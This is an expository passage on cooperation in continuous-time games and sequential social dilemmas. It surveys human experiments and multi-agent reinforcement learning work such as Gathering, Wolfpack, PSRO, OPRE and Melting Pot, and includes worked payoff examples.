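Seeing the other player's choice helps a player who can still respond to it. When choices are final, that is the player who moves second, who can use the information to exploit a cooperator. The cooperator can use it too if choices are reversible, by responding to a defection before the defector benefits.

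The last moments of each period in Friedman and Oprea's experiment resemble a game in which choices are final. If a partner needs 0.6 seconds to respond, nobody can punish a defection in the last 0.6 seconds. The sudden fall in cooperation at the end therefore fits the same explanation.

Letting players move at different times is not enough by itself to sustain cooperation. Friedman and Oprea cite Huberman and Glance (1993), who found that cooperation disappeared when players moved asynchronously in versions of the repeated game where players occupy positions in space. The comparison with Unakafov and colleagues also has limits, since they simulated evolution, while Friedman and Oprea observed students for about an hour. The arithmetic of retaliation explains why the results might point in opposite directions, but none of these studies varied only whether a choice was final.

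### When players don't know when the game will end

In games played in rounds, a known ending usually reduces cooperation. Dal Bó (2005) found that people cooperated more when chance determined the last round than when they knew it in advance. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment on whether this also holds when players can react quickly.

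Students in Bologna played 23 games, each with a new partner, and could switch between cooperating and defecting about six times a second by touching a screen. Each player earned 1 point per second when both cooperated and 0 when both defected. When only one defected, the defector earned 2 points per second and the cooperator lost 2. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds. Others could end at any moment and lasted 20 or 60 seconds on average. The table gives the percentage of time players cooperated over all 23 games.

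| Length | Fixed ending: mean | Fixed ending: median | Random ending: mean | Random ending: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 65.5 | 84.0 | 66.9 | 84.8 |
| 20 seconds | 63.3 | 79.2 | 52.3 | 47.0 |

The 60-second games with a fixed ending reproduced Friedman and Oprea's result, with a median cooperation rate of 91 per cent from the thirteenth game on. A random ending made no significant difference to cooperation in games of that length. In the short games, a random ending reduced cooperation, the opposite of what Dal Bó had found.

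With experience, players in Bologna learned to defect later, whereas people in games played in rounds typically learn to defect earlier, as if they were slowly discovering backward induction. In the 60-second games with a fixed ending, pairs that stopped cooperating did so on average 17.7 seconds before the end in the first six games and 7.1 seconds before it in the last five. In the 20-second games, the average fell from 7.4 to 3.8 seconds. The players also became faster at answering defections, but this did not account for the change.

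None of the theories above explains why a random ending reduces cooperation. Bigoni and colleagues attribute it to how people learn. A player who always defects earns 2 points per second against a cooperator who hasn't yet reacted, and nothing once the cooperator gives up, which took about one and a half seconds. In a game of exactly 60 seconds, the defector averages about 0.06 points per second, far below the 1 point from mutual cooperation. With random endings and an average length of 20 seconds, the defector averages about 0.48, because some games stop before the cooperator has had much time to react. Players therefore learn less consistently that cooperation is worthwhile. A simple learning model, in which players favour whatever has earned them high scores before, captured almost all the differences between the treatments.

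The researchers checked this with an additional treatment that used the same varied lengths as the short games with random endings, but told players each game's length in advance. Cooperation averaged 57.1 per cent, between the 63.3 per cent in games of exactly 20 seconds and the 52.3 per cent in games with random endings, so both the variation in length and its unpredictability seem to have reduced cooperation. The two seemed to matter about equally in the raw averages, but unpredictability mattered more after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants.

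Whether the ending was fixed or random also affected when people cooperated. Bigoni and colleagues' 2011 draft reports that in the 60-second games with a fixed ending, 83 per cent of players began by cooperating, but 18 per cent were cooperating at the last instant. With a random ending, 75 per cent began by cooperating and 65 per cent were cooperating when the game stopped. Players who don't know when the game will end can't wait until the final seconds to defect safely.

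### Removing the reaction lag

People need time to react, so an ordinary experiment can only approximate the games that Simon and Stinchcombe analysed. In *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, Calford and Oprea (2017) removed this delay from the game. Their software stopped the game clock whenever anything changed, as the blog post *Continuous vs. Discrete Time* describes. The players then decided how to respond while no time passed in the game, and the computer carried out their responses at the instant the clock restarted.

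Calford and Oprea used a simple timing game rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, and compared three arrangements: continuous time with the frozen clock, continuous time with natural reaction lags, and time divided into steps. Players behaved very differently with the frozen clock than they did in steps, as the theory of continuous time implies.

A sharper test used natural reaction lags. In some versions of the game, subgame-perfect equilibrium implies that any lag, however short, should make people behave as they do when play proceeds in steps. People did so in some settings, but behaviour moved towards the level seen in steps as the lag grew, and towards the level seen with the frozen clock as it shrank.

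This gradual change supports near-equilibrium reasoning, in which a small lag creates only a small temptation. It also resembles Huck and Müller's experimental result. Bagwell had argued that noise in the signal should remove the leader's advantage, but leaders in their experiment still committed. Calford and Oprea attribute their result to strategic uncertainty, or doubt about which strategy the other player will follow.

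A short lag is useful only if players can tell what they are reacting to. In the two-player experiments above, players could see or infer their partner's current choice without error. Bigoni and colleagues caution that imperfect observation may limit or prevent cooperation when people act frequently, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz showed in theory in 2007. Two firms may therefore cooperate much less than the students did if they can change prices every second but learn of each other's prices only through fluctuating sales.

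### Larger groups and finer choices

With more than two players, seeing a defection at once may not be enough to sustain cooperation. In *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had people play continuous-time Prisoner's Dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six or nine. Games ended at random after an average of 60 seconds. Each player earned 14 if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected. These payoffs, and those for a lone defector or a lone cooperator, were the same in every group size. This kept the temptation to defect from full cooperation constant, which earlier experiments on group size had generally not done.

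Average cooperation nevertheless fell as group size increased, from 57 per cent in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more over the 21 games, while larger groups did not. Groups of four or more rarely achieved full cooperation and lost almost all their remaining cooperation within the first minute of a game.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to strategic uncertainty. Suppose each of the other players is a conditional cooperator with probability one half and otherwise always defects. The chance that all the others are willing to cooperate is 1 in 2 in a pair but 1 in 256 in a group of nine. If a single defection makes all the conditional cooperators give up, quick reactions only make cooperation collapse sooner. Players could see what share of the group was cooperating but not who had defected. Even if they had known, withdrawing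 their own cooperation would have hurt everyone else in the group.

Lowering the payoff for cooperating alone reduced cooperation, and raising the payoff for defecting alone reduced it further. With the higher payoff for defecting alone, a lone defector and a lone cooperator together earned as much as two cooperators, so a pair could do equally well by taking turns defecting.

Other experiments suggest that groups need more than fast reactions to cooperate. According to Martínez-Martínez and Normann's review, Benndorf and colleagues found almost no cooperation in groups of 12, even in continuous time. Oprea and colleagues found that communication had a strong effect in a four-player public goods game in continuous time. Communication can help because players can tell each other what they intend before anyone has to take a risk.

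In half of their sessions, Martínez-Martínez and Normann replaced the choice between cooperation and defection with a slider, which let players cooperate to any degree between the two. Cooperation was much lower with the slider than without it. Hardly any groups approached full cooperation, and those that did were pairs. In principle, the slider should make cooperation safer, because a player could begin with a small contribution and increase it step by step as others matched it, but too few players were willing to raise their contribution first and wait for the others to follow.

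In Lewen and colleagues' cursor game, by contrast, partners accepted most invitations to cooperate. A player waiting at a joint target was hard to misread. A small slider movement shows a player's intention much less clearly, which may be one reason graded offers failed to build cooperation. The two games also differed in payoffs and in how players were matched, so the comparison can only suggest this explanation.

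## How are dilemmas modelled when cooperating takes many steps?

In the continuous-time experiments, players could switch from defection to cooperation with a single tap, but hunting a stag takes longer. A hunter has to find the animal, approach it and meet a partner there, and anyone watching may guess the plan well before the hunt is over. Machine-learning researchers study such dilemmas in simulated worlds, where learning programs called agents move one small step at a time.

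### The parts of a partially observable Markov game

A Markov game takes place in many short steps, or ticks. At each tick all players act, and their joint actions move the world from one state to the next. The game is partially observable if each player sees only part of the state. The table lists the parts of a Markov game, using Gathering as the example. In Gathering, which Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017, two players collect apples on a grid.

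| Part | Meaning | In Gathering |
|---|---|---|
| States | All the situations the world can be in | Where the players and apples are, and which way each player faces |
| Observation function | What each player sees in each state | The squares up to 15 ahead and 10 to either side |
| Actions | What a player can do in one tick | Step in one of four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam, or stand still |
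| Transition function | How likely each next state is, given the present state and everyone's actions | A player moves, or an apple disappears or grows back |
| Reward function | What each player earns in that tick | 1 point for collecting an apple |
| Policy | How likely a player is to take each action, given what the player sees | For example, "walk towards the nearest apple" |

The name "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions, and not on how the world got there. A player's long-run payoff is the average, over everything that chance might do, of

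r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward in the first tick, r₁ the reward in the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Leibo and colleagues normally set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 ticks away counted about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

In a partially observable stochastic game, players might not see even their own rewards. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a thief who steals a wallet and doesn't look inside until later. Du and colleagues note that researchers who study mixed motives use this kind of game so often that they sometimes omit the words "partially observable".

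### How a plan leaks while a player carries it out

Players move simultaneously within each tick, as in a matrix game, but a single tick decides very little. To drive a rival away in Gathering, a player has to get within range, line up the beam and hit the rival twice. Both players get a new view after every tick, so a rival who sees the attacker approaching can step aside.

An episode of Gathering lasts 1,000 ticks, so the shortest possible reaction lag is a thousandth of the game. A player who has to walk somewhere to respond needs longer.

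The chance of seeing what the other player is doing now depends on where the players stand and which way they face, rather than being a fixed number like p_see. Players can't see behind themselves, so someone who approaches from behind reveals less, and someone who turns towards a rival learns more. Both players can also learn about each other in the same tick, whereas in a round of a transparent game at most one of them sees the other's choice.

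### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, players collect apples, which grow back after some time. Players can also fire a beam at each other, and a player hit twice is out of the game for a while. Hitting someone earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues therefore treated frequent use of the beam as defection and leaving the other player alone as cooperation.

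In their second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, which is larger if both are in range. The idea is that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two can defend it. The agents found two ways to cooperate by hunting together. Some met first and then hunted as a pair, while others found the prey and waited next to it for their partner. The second method resembles the invitations in Lewen and colleagues' cursor game, where a player waited at a joint target.

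Each agent was a neural network that learned by trial and error to estimate the long-run payoff of each action, given what it could see. It treated the other agent as part of the environment and did not reason about what that agent was learning. After 40 million ticks of training in Gathering, agents used the beam more when apples were scarce or when a hit kept the other agent out of the game for longer. In Wolfpack, they hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or when wolves could share a capture from further away.

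### Turning policies into a payoff table

Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma using a Markov game and two non-overlapping sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. R is a player's long-run payoff when both players follow cooperative policies, and P is the payoff when both follow defecting ones. T is the payoff for following a defecting policy against a cooperative one, and S is the payoff for following a cooperative policy against a defecting one. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these payoffs meet the four conditions for a social dilemma from at least one starting state.

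Many policies may be neither cooperative nor defecting, because an agent can be slightly or moderately aggressive. The definition therefore sets two cut-off points on a scale such as the rate of beam use. Policies below the lower cut-off count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and the definition excludes those in between.

To estimate the payoffs in Gathering, the researchers did the following:

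1. They trained agents in many versions of the game, varying how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit kept a player out.
2. They took policies that agents had learned with plentiful apples and short absences as cooperative, and policies learned with scarce apples and long absences as defecting.
3. They drew one policy of each kind for each player and ran them against each other, one episode at a time.
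4. They entered the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table, and repeated the process with new draws until the averages settled.

The result is an empirical payoff matrix, which the researchers calculated for each version of each game. In Gathering, most of the versions that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove the rival and take all the apples. Fear arose because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one had no time alone with the apples, while two aggressive players kept removing each other, so each had some. Wolfpack produced the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, depending on its settings. Some versions of both games were not dilemmas at all.

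Step 2 is a weak point because it sorts policies by the environment where the agents learned them. This assumes that an agent trained in a harsh environment will also behave aggressively in a generous one.

### Why larger networks had opposite effects

Leibo and colleagues then varied the agents themselves. With more units in their neural networks, agents defected *more* in Gathering and *less* in Wolfpack.

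The two games differ in which behaviour is harder to learn. A peaceful agent in Gathering can mostly ignore its rival and walk to the nearest apple, but an aggressive one has to aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because an agent has to keep track of its partner. A larger network makes the harder behaviour easier to learn, which is aggression in Gathering and joint hunting in Wolfpack.

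Nobody could have predicted this from the payoffs alone, because anyone who modelled both situations as Prisoner's Dilemmas would expect a change in the players to affect both in roughly the same way.

Two other changes did affect defection in the same way in both games. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more, which makes sense in Gathering because an attack brings no reward until the rival is gone. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less. The researchers suggest that the extra experience helped agents evade attacks in Gathering and coordinate with partners in Wolfpack.

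### What the table leaves out

Leibo and colleagues describe the empirical matrix as showing what would happen if players chose their policies once, at the start. This brings back the assumption of a single choice, which the Markov game was meant to remove. The scores still reflect how the policies react to each other, because they come from playing the policies against each other. But the matrix has no row for a player who begins with one policy, sees what the other player is doing and switches to a different one.

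In *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2023) point out that almost all studies using this method, known as empirical game-theoretic analysis, rely on tables of this kind, which treat each strategy as a single indivisible choice. They propose estimating a simplified game tree instead.

In Konicki and colleagues' main example, player 1 chooses one of ten actions, which affects whether event A or event B occurs. Player 2 sees the event but not the action, then chooses one of ten actions. The event leaks noisy information about player 1's choice, like the signal in Bagwell's game. A strategy for player 2 specifies one action after A and one after B, so she has 100 strategies, and a table of all strategy pairs has 1,000 cells. The game tree has only 200 end points, and each simulated game provides information about every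 strategy pair that could have led to the same end point. The tree therefore gives more accurate estimates from the same amount of simulation. They found that including even a little of the order of events greatly reduced the error.

The 2017 agents also had no memory, a limitation that a better table would not fix. Each chose its action from its current view alone, which showed where the other player was but not where it had been a moment earlier or whether it had fired the beam 20 ticks ago. An agent could dodge an attacker it could see, but it could not retaliate for an earlier attack once the attacker had moved out of view. This rules out most of the conditional cooperation discussed in earlier sections, and it may be one reason why patience did not help these agents cooperate. It also meant they could use only a small part of the information that leaks while a player carries out a plan.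 Later researchers have given agents memory, and some have built agents specifically to infer what others are doing.

### A stag hunter who can turn back

A small example shows how much difference a reaction can make. The numbers are an original illustration and do not come from any study.

Take the Stag Hunt used so far and add a third policy. A hunter following it sets out for the stag, but turns back and hunts hare if the other hunter is heading for the hares. The wasted walk costs 0.2 points. These are player 1's payoffs:

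| Player 1's policy | Partner always hunts stag | Partner sets out for the stag but may turn back | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hunt stag | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Set out, but turn back if necessary | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Without the new policy, player 1 should hunt stag only if he thinks his partner is at least 50% likely to hunt stag too. Suppose both hunters can turn back, and let p be the probability that player 1's partner sets out for the stag.

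1. If he sets out, he expects 4p + 0.8(1 − p), or 0.8 + 3.2p.
2. If he hunts hare, he gets 1 whatever his partner does, because a partner who set out for the stag will turn back and compete with him for the hares.
3. Setting out is at least as good when 0.8 + 3.2p ≥ 1, which means p ≥ 1/16.

The required belief falls from 1/2 to 1/16, partly because a failed attempt now loses him only 0.2 points instead of 1. That change alone would lower it to 1/6, which is the required belief if a cooperative partner never turns back. It falls further because a cooperative partner can turn back, so hunting hare no longer earns 3 points while the partner is stuck with the stag.

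Mutual hare hunting is still an equilibrium, since a hunter who is sure that his partner will hunt hare would lose 0.2 points by setting out for the stag. But even a small chance that his partner will hunt stag makes setting out worthwhile, provided the hunters can see each other. If each has only a 50% chance of noticing in time that the other has gone for the hares, the required probability that the partner will hunt stag rises to about 0.23.

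### Why the same policy fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The policy seems to work in the Prisoner's Dilemma too. Suppose a player starts by cooperating and switches to defection, again losing 0.2 from its payoff, if the other player starts to defect. Two such players earn 3 each. A player who openly defects against one of them earns only 1, so cooperating appears to be the best response. With only these policies in the table, the Prisoner's Dilemma looks like a Stag Hunt, and a player should start by cooperating if the chance that the other will do the same is at least 1 in 11.

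A player can also feint by behaving like a cooperator until it is too late for the other to turn back, and then defecting. Against a player who follows the turn-back policy, a feint earns 4 instead of 3 and leaves the other player with 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore no longer an equilibrium. If both players feint, both defect and get 1 each.

In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who feints and then runs for the hares gets 3 when he could have had 4, so he has no reason to feint. Seeing how a partner begins reduces fear, because a player can withdraw before a defector does much damage. But it doesn't remove greed, because a player who wants to exploit a cooperator can begin exactly as a cooperator would.

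The feint is this profitable only because the payoff depends on how the game ends. In Friedman and Oprea's experiment, players earned points throughout the period, so a player who defected late earned the higher rate only for the last few moments.

An empirical payoff matrix can also mislead if it lacks an important policy. In this example, a table without the feint shows a cooperative equilibrium that doesn't exist in the full game. Konicki and colleagues describe a common remedy, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Researchers work out how players would behave given the policies already in the table, train a new agent to do as well as possible against that behaviour, add its policy to the table and repeat. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025) combines this search with game trees, which also let researchers apply stricter tests than Nash equilibrium,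 such as whether a player would really carry out a threat.

### When learners fail for reasons the table can't show

Even a correct table may be a poor guide to what agents will learn. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, built eight versions of a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Two agents each earned 25 points if they reached the stag together. An agent earned 2 points for reaching a plant and lost 1 for reaching the stag alone. An episode ended once both agents had received a reward. The versions differed in whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places, and in whether the stag approached the nearest agent or moved randomly.

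In five versions the agents often learned to hunt together. In the other three they almost always gathered plants, and in all three the stag wandered at random. More training and different settings for the learning program didn't help. But when the researchers first trained agents without any reward for plants and then restored it, the agents learned to hunt and kept doing so much of the time.

Yasir and colleagues used these agents as cooperators and the plant gatherers as defectors, and estimated a payoff matrix for each of the three versions. All three were Stag Hunts. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how likely a partner must be to cooperate before hunting becomes the better choice.

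| Starting places | R | S | T | P | Belief needed to hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and stag both fixed | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Agents random, stag fixed | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 14% |
| Agents and stag both random | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 19% |

The "risk-dominant" equilibrium is the safer choice for a player who is unsure of the partner, usually defined as the choice that does better when the partner is equally likely to hunt or gather. Yasir and colleagues apply the term to gathering plants, but on these figures hunting clearly fits the definition. Fear that the partner won't hunt is therefore a poor explanation for what the agents learned.

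Another of the paper's results supports this. A single program trained to control both agents and maximise their combined reward did about equally badly in the same three versions, even though it had no partner to distrust. The problem is more likely that two untrained agents seldom reach a wandering stag at the same moment, so they learn to gather plants before they discover how much reward a joint hunt brings. Partial observability did not cause this, because the agents could see the whole grid.

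The "cooperative" agents were cooperative only to a degree. The values of R are all far below 25, so even the agents trained to hunt must often have ended up with a plant.

### Unequal players and larger groups

The original definition assumes that both players get the same payoff in the same situation. *Fairness over Equality* drops this assumption. It calls a sequential social dilemma asymmetric if at least one of R, P, S and T differs between players and each player's own payoffs still meet the four conditions.

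Inequality makes it harder to infer what someone has done from what they have earned. When players are equal, a high score may be a sign of greed. In the game Harvest, ten agents share apples that stop growing back if they pick too many. In one version, five agents earned 1.5 points per apple and the other five earned 0.5, so an agent in the first group could earn more than its neighbours without taking more than its share.

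The researchers tested agents with a built-in dislike of unequal rewards, which had encouraged cooperation in earlier work with equal players. Under one version of this rule, the low earners stopped moving. Under another, the low earners appeared to aim their beams at the high earners, because removing them narrowed the gap in rewards. The agents cooperated more when the researchers compared each agent's reward with its own best and worst results so far, gave some agents' social motives more weight than others', and let agents pass on estimates of how others were doing. With these estimates, agents no longer needed to know everyone's rewards at all times, and they did about as well as agents that had this information.

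For groups of more than two, *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of such games, plots the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector against how many of the other players cooperate, then compares the two curves. This still requires deciding which policies count as cooperative. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) avoids that decision. Each player keeps a share s of their own rewards and divides the rest equally among the others. The measure is the largest s at which independent learners earn as much in total as agents trained to maximise the group's reward.

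For the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, we can work out by hand how much of their rewards players must give up for cooperation to be the better choice. Let s be the share a player keeps. Against a cooperator, a player gets 3 by cooperating and 4s by defecting. Against a defector, the player gets 4(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases if s is below 3/4, so each player would have to give up slightly more than a quarter of their rewards. In a Markov game, the researchers have to estimate this figure by training agents repeatedly. They used agents with memory in games of up to seven players. In a game with a shared stock of apples, groups of two to four managed the stock well even without sharing rewards, while groups of five to seven depleted it.

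Researchers still use Gathering, though no longer only with agents that learn by trial and error. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) reports that when language models wrote the players' policies as code and revised them after seeing the results, the best programs scored 4.59, compared with 0.77 for a conventional learning agent. These programs divided the map into territories and never used the beam. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean that self-interested players would cooperate. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which uses this approach in the same kind of game, one program controls all the players. The paper points out that their cooperation results from joint planning and is not an equilibrium among self-interested players.

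### The same game as a tree or as beliefs about beliefs

Kovařík and colleagues describe how to draw any partially observable Markov game that is certain to end as a game tree. At each tick, player 1's action comes first in the tree and player 2's comes second, with an information set that hides player 1's action from player 2. A chance move then determines the next state, and both players receive their new views. A player's information sets depend on everything that player has seen and done, so a leak splits them into smaller ones as the game goes on. The conversion also works in reverse for trees in which players never forget anything and always know how much time has passed.

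The game tree for Gathering is too large to draw. Two players with eight actions each have 64 combinations of actions per tick, which gives about 10¹⁸⁰⁶ possible sequences over 1,000 ticks. A player in such a tree would also normally remember the whole game, which the 2017 agents did not.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, model decisions from a single player's point of view. In their interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP), the player is uncertain about both the physical world and the other player, including what the other believes. She updates these beliefs with Bayes' rule after each observation, and solving the model gives an action for each set of beliefs. *NestRL* (2026), which uses the I-POMDP to train AI systems to work with people, explains that a level-1 player reasons about what the other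 will do, while a level-2 player also reasons about how the other reasons about her.

The Stag Hunt illustration can also be described this way. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that his partner is willing to hunt the stag, just below the 1/16 (6.25 per cent) he needs to set out. He waits for one tick and sees her step towards it. A willing partner would do this 90 per cent of the time, and a hare hunter 30 per cent, because some of the hares are in the same direction. By Bayes' rule his belief rises to about 14 per cent, so he should now set out. If his partner is a level-2 player, she can foresee this and take the step partly to encourage him. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner planning a feint would have the same reason to take such a step.

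## How do learning agents work out what others are doing?

The stag hunter at the end of the previous section could update his belief because he already knew how often willing and unwilling partners take a first step towards the stag. A learning agent does not start out knowing these frequencies, so it has to learn from experience which observations reveal another player's plan and how to respond to them.

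### Reading the gaps on the map

Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *OPtions as REsponses* with a game they built called Running With Scissors, which spreads rock-paper-scissors over a 13-by-21 grid. Two players start in random places, and each sees only a 4-by-4 area. The grid contains 36 items, each a rock, a paper or a pair of scissors. A player who steps on an item adds it to an inventory that starts with one of each kind. The game ends when either player tags the other at close range, or after 500 ticks.

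The score depends only on the proportions of the two inventories, not on who tags whom. A player holding mostly paper beats one holding mostly rock, and wins by more if both inventories are purer.

Neither player can see the other's inventory. But half of the 36 squares hold the same item in every game, so a player who has learned the map knows what those squares should contain. Empty squares where rocks normally lie show that the opponent has been collecting rocks, even if the opponent is out of sight. Each rock the opponent collects adds to this evidence and makes it harder for the opponent to change plan.

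Players benefit from scouting for these gaps. Against an opponent who is equally likely to collect any of the three items, a player who chooses without scouting wins, loses and draws equally often, for an average score of zero. A player who first finds out what the opponent is collecting can collect the item that beats it. But scouting takes time, so the scout collects less along the way, and the opponent may force a meeting before the scout is ready. An opponent who expects to be watched can also feint, for example by taking a few rocks to lure the scout into collecting paper, then switching to scissors.

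### The same rules with a dilemma's payoffs

Running With Scissors is zero-sum, so one player's gain is always the other's loss and the game is not a social dilemma. Its players always want to hide their plans, whereas a stag hunter wants a willing partner to see what he is doing. Players in both kinds of game still have to infer each other's plans. A plan develops through many small acts that leave traces, and a player has to decide how long to keep looking before committing.

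*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) kept the collecting but changed the payoffs. Melting Pot is a collection of more than 50 simulated worlds for testing how agents behave with partners they have never met. In its versions of the three dilemmas, players collect two kinds of item, one for cooperation and one for defection. When one player fires a beam at another, each receives the payoff they would get on average if both chose randomly between cooperating and defecting, in proportion to the items they hold.

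| Game | R | S | T | P | Best choice against a partner who never changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | The opposite of the partner's choice |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | The same as the partner's choice |

Players can cooperate to different degrees, depending on the mix of items they hold. Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma collects four cooperation items and the other collects two defection items. Including the items they started with, player 1 is five-sixths cooperative and player 2 is one-quarter cooperative. Player 1 earns about 0.96 and player 2 earns 3.88. A player who sees signs of defection before the two meet can limit its losses by collecting some defection items too.

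These payoffs for Chicken fail the third condition for a social dilemma, because players average 3.5 if they take turns giving way but get only 3 if both always give way. Agapiou and colleagues therefore expect a good agent to alternate when its partner copies its previous move.

The two-player versions usually include more than 50 meetings, so a player needs to know how its partner would respond to a different choice, as well as what the partner is choosing now. In one test the partner always cooperates. In another it cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. Both partners collect the same items, so the traces they leave on the map reveal their current choice but don't distinguish them. The agent could find out which partner it has by defecting, but this would permanently end cooperation with the unforgiving one.

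With eight players, a player can also use the traces to work out what the group is doing. If most players cooperate, the cooperation items run short, which makes it fairly obvious that few are defecting. In the Stag Hunt, a player can look for others who are collecting stag items and try to meet them.

### How OPRE sorts its opponents

An agent that collects rocks and loses to paper can't tell from the score whether it chose the wrong item or collected the right one badly. If it changes how it collects rocks, it may spoil a skill that would have beaten scissors. Vezhnevets and colleagues designed an agent called OPRE, short for "options as responses", to separate the two kinds of mistake. During training, OPRE uses a record of what its opponent saw, which it doesn't have during play. The researchers compare this to an athlete watching a replay after a match.

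1. In training, one neural network reads the opponent's view and divides the possible situations into 16 categories. It learns the categories that best predict the agent's own reward, so it can ignore differences between opponents that don't affect the score.
2. The agent learns a separate response to each category, such as finding and collecting paper.
3. A second network, which receives only what the agent itself has seen so far, learns to guess the category that the first network chose.
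4. During play, the agent uses only the second network's guess to choose among its responses.

The guess is a set of probabilities. If the agent gives category z the probability p(z), and its response to z would take action a with probability η(a | z), it takes that action with probability

Σ p(z) × η(a | z),

where the sum runs over all 16 categories. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure that the opponent is collecting rock and otherwise suspects scissors. If its response to rock would step left 90 per cent of the time and its response to scissors 10 per cent, it steps left 74 per cent of the time.

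When the agent guesses the wrong category, training mainly corrects the guess and leaves the response unchanged. In one recorded game, the opponent always collected rock and started on the far side of the map. The OPRE agent crossed over and looked at the area where rocks lie. At that moment its probabilities changed sharply, and it collected paper and then tagged the opponent.

### Does it work against strangers?

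The researchers trained a separate set of opponents, most of which received extra points for collecting only one kind of item. The agents under test had trained only against others of the same design, so they had never met these opponents. Two conventional designs scored barely above zero against them, about what chance would give, while OPRE did much better. In a tournament of about 20 million games among 120 agents and the separate opponents, versions of OPRE took the top 16 places.

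The conventional agents learned to beat the one-item opponents when they trained directly against them, and one of these agents outperformed the standard OPRE agent in Running With Scissors. But they had no way to apply what they had learned to unfamiliar opponents.

OPRE's agents beat unfamiliar opponents only narrowly. They had trained against each other, and an agent that collects only paper is easy to beat for an opponent that scouts. They therefore learned to hedge, even though collecting only paper is the best plan against an opponent that collects only rock.

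A conventional agent that was also trained to predict its opponent's inventory still fell well short of OPRE. Letting a conventional agent use the opponent's view in training, but only to estimate how well it was doing, also made little difference. OPRE seems to benefit from linking each guess about the opponent to a separately learned response.

Later results for OPRE were less favourable. Agapiou and colleagues tested it and two general-purpose designs on the whole Melting Pot collection, and OPRE came last on average. On Running With Scissors, all three scored close to random. The test opponents were more varied than before, and in games with many players the new version of OPRE averaged its information about all of them. The researchers also caution that they did not tune the designs carefully. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt versions, agents trained to maximise the group's average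 reward did best, so changing the agents' reward helped more there than OPRE's method of inferring what others are doing.

An agent may also need to work out what another player knows. *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Moreno, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which Player 1 must open one of two doors. One hides a tiger and the other a prize. If she waits and listens, there is a 50 per cent chance that a growl reveals the tiger's door. Player 2 is further away, so he hears any growl but can't tell where it comes from. He has to predict whether she will open a door or keep listening.

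After a growl, player 2 still thinks each door is equally likely to hide the tiger, but he now knows that player 1 knows which door it is. An agent that estimates only the tiger's location would miss this, because its estimate is 50 per cent with or without a growl. Moreno and colleagues built agents that estimate other players' beliefs as well as the state of the game. In their experiments, which included Running With Scissors, these agents outperformed agents of equal capacity that didn't estimate beliefs, and estimating beliefs about beliefs improved performance further.

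### When the partner's acts are out of sight

Sometimes a player can't see what its partner does or leaves behind. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies a game called Fishery, in which two players live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see across it. Young fish appear on each side and swim to the other, where they mature. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3. Both players do better if each leaves the young fish for the other, but each gains by also catching the young fish on their own side.

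A player here can't copy the partner's last move, because she never sees it. She does see her own catch. The proposed rule is to cooperate as long as her average reward so far is above a threshold and to defect otherwise. The threshold lies between two averages:

threshold = (1 − α) × (her average if both cooperate) + α × (her average if she cooperates and the partner defects).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees for games where average rewards don't depend on how the game begins. If the partner always cooperates, both players end up with the average reward from mutual cooperation. If the partner's behavior keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold, the partner ends up with no more than the average reward from mutual defection.

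This example, which is not from the paper, shows how noise affects the rule. Suppose two players play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, and each sees only their own payoff. Each round, that payoff includes normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Player 1 cooperates for a number of rounds before applying the rule. With α at one half, her threshold is 1.5, midway between the 3 she averages when player 2 cooperates and the 0 she averages when player 2 defects.

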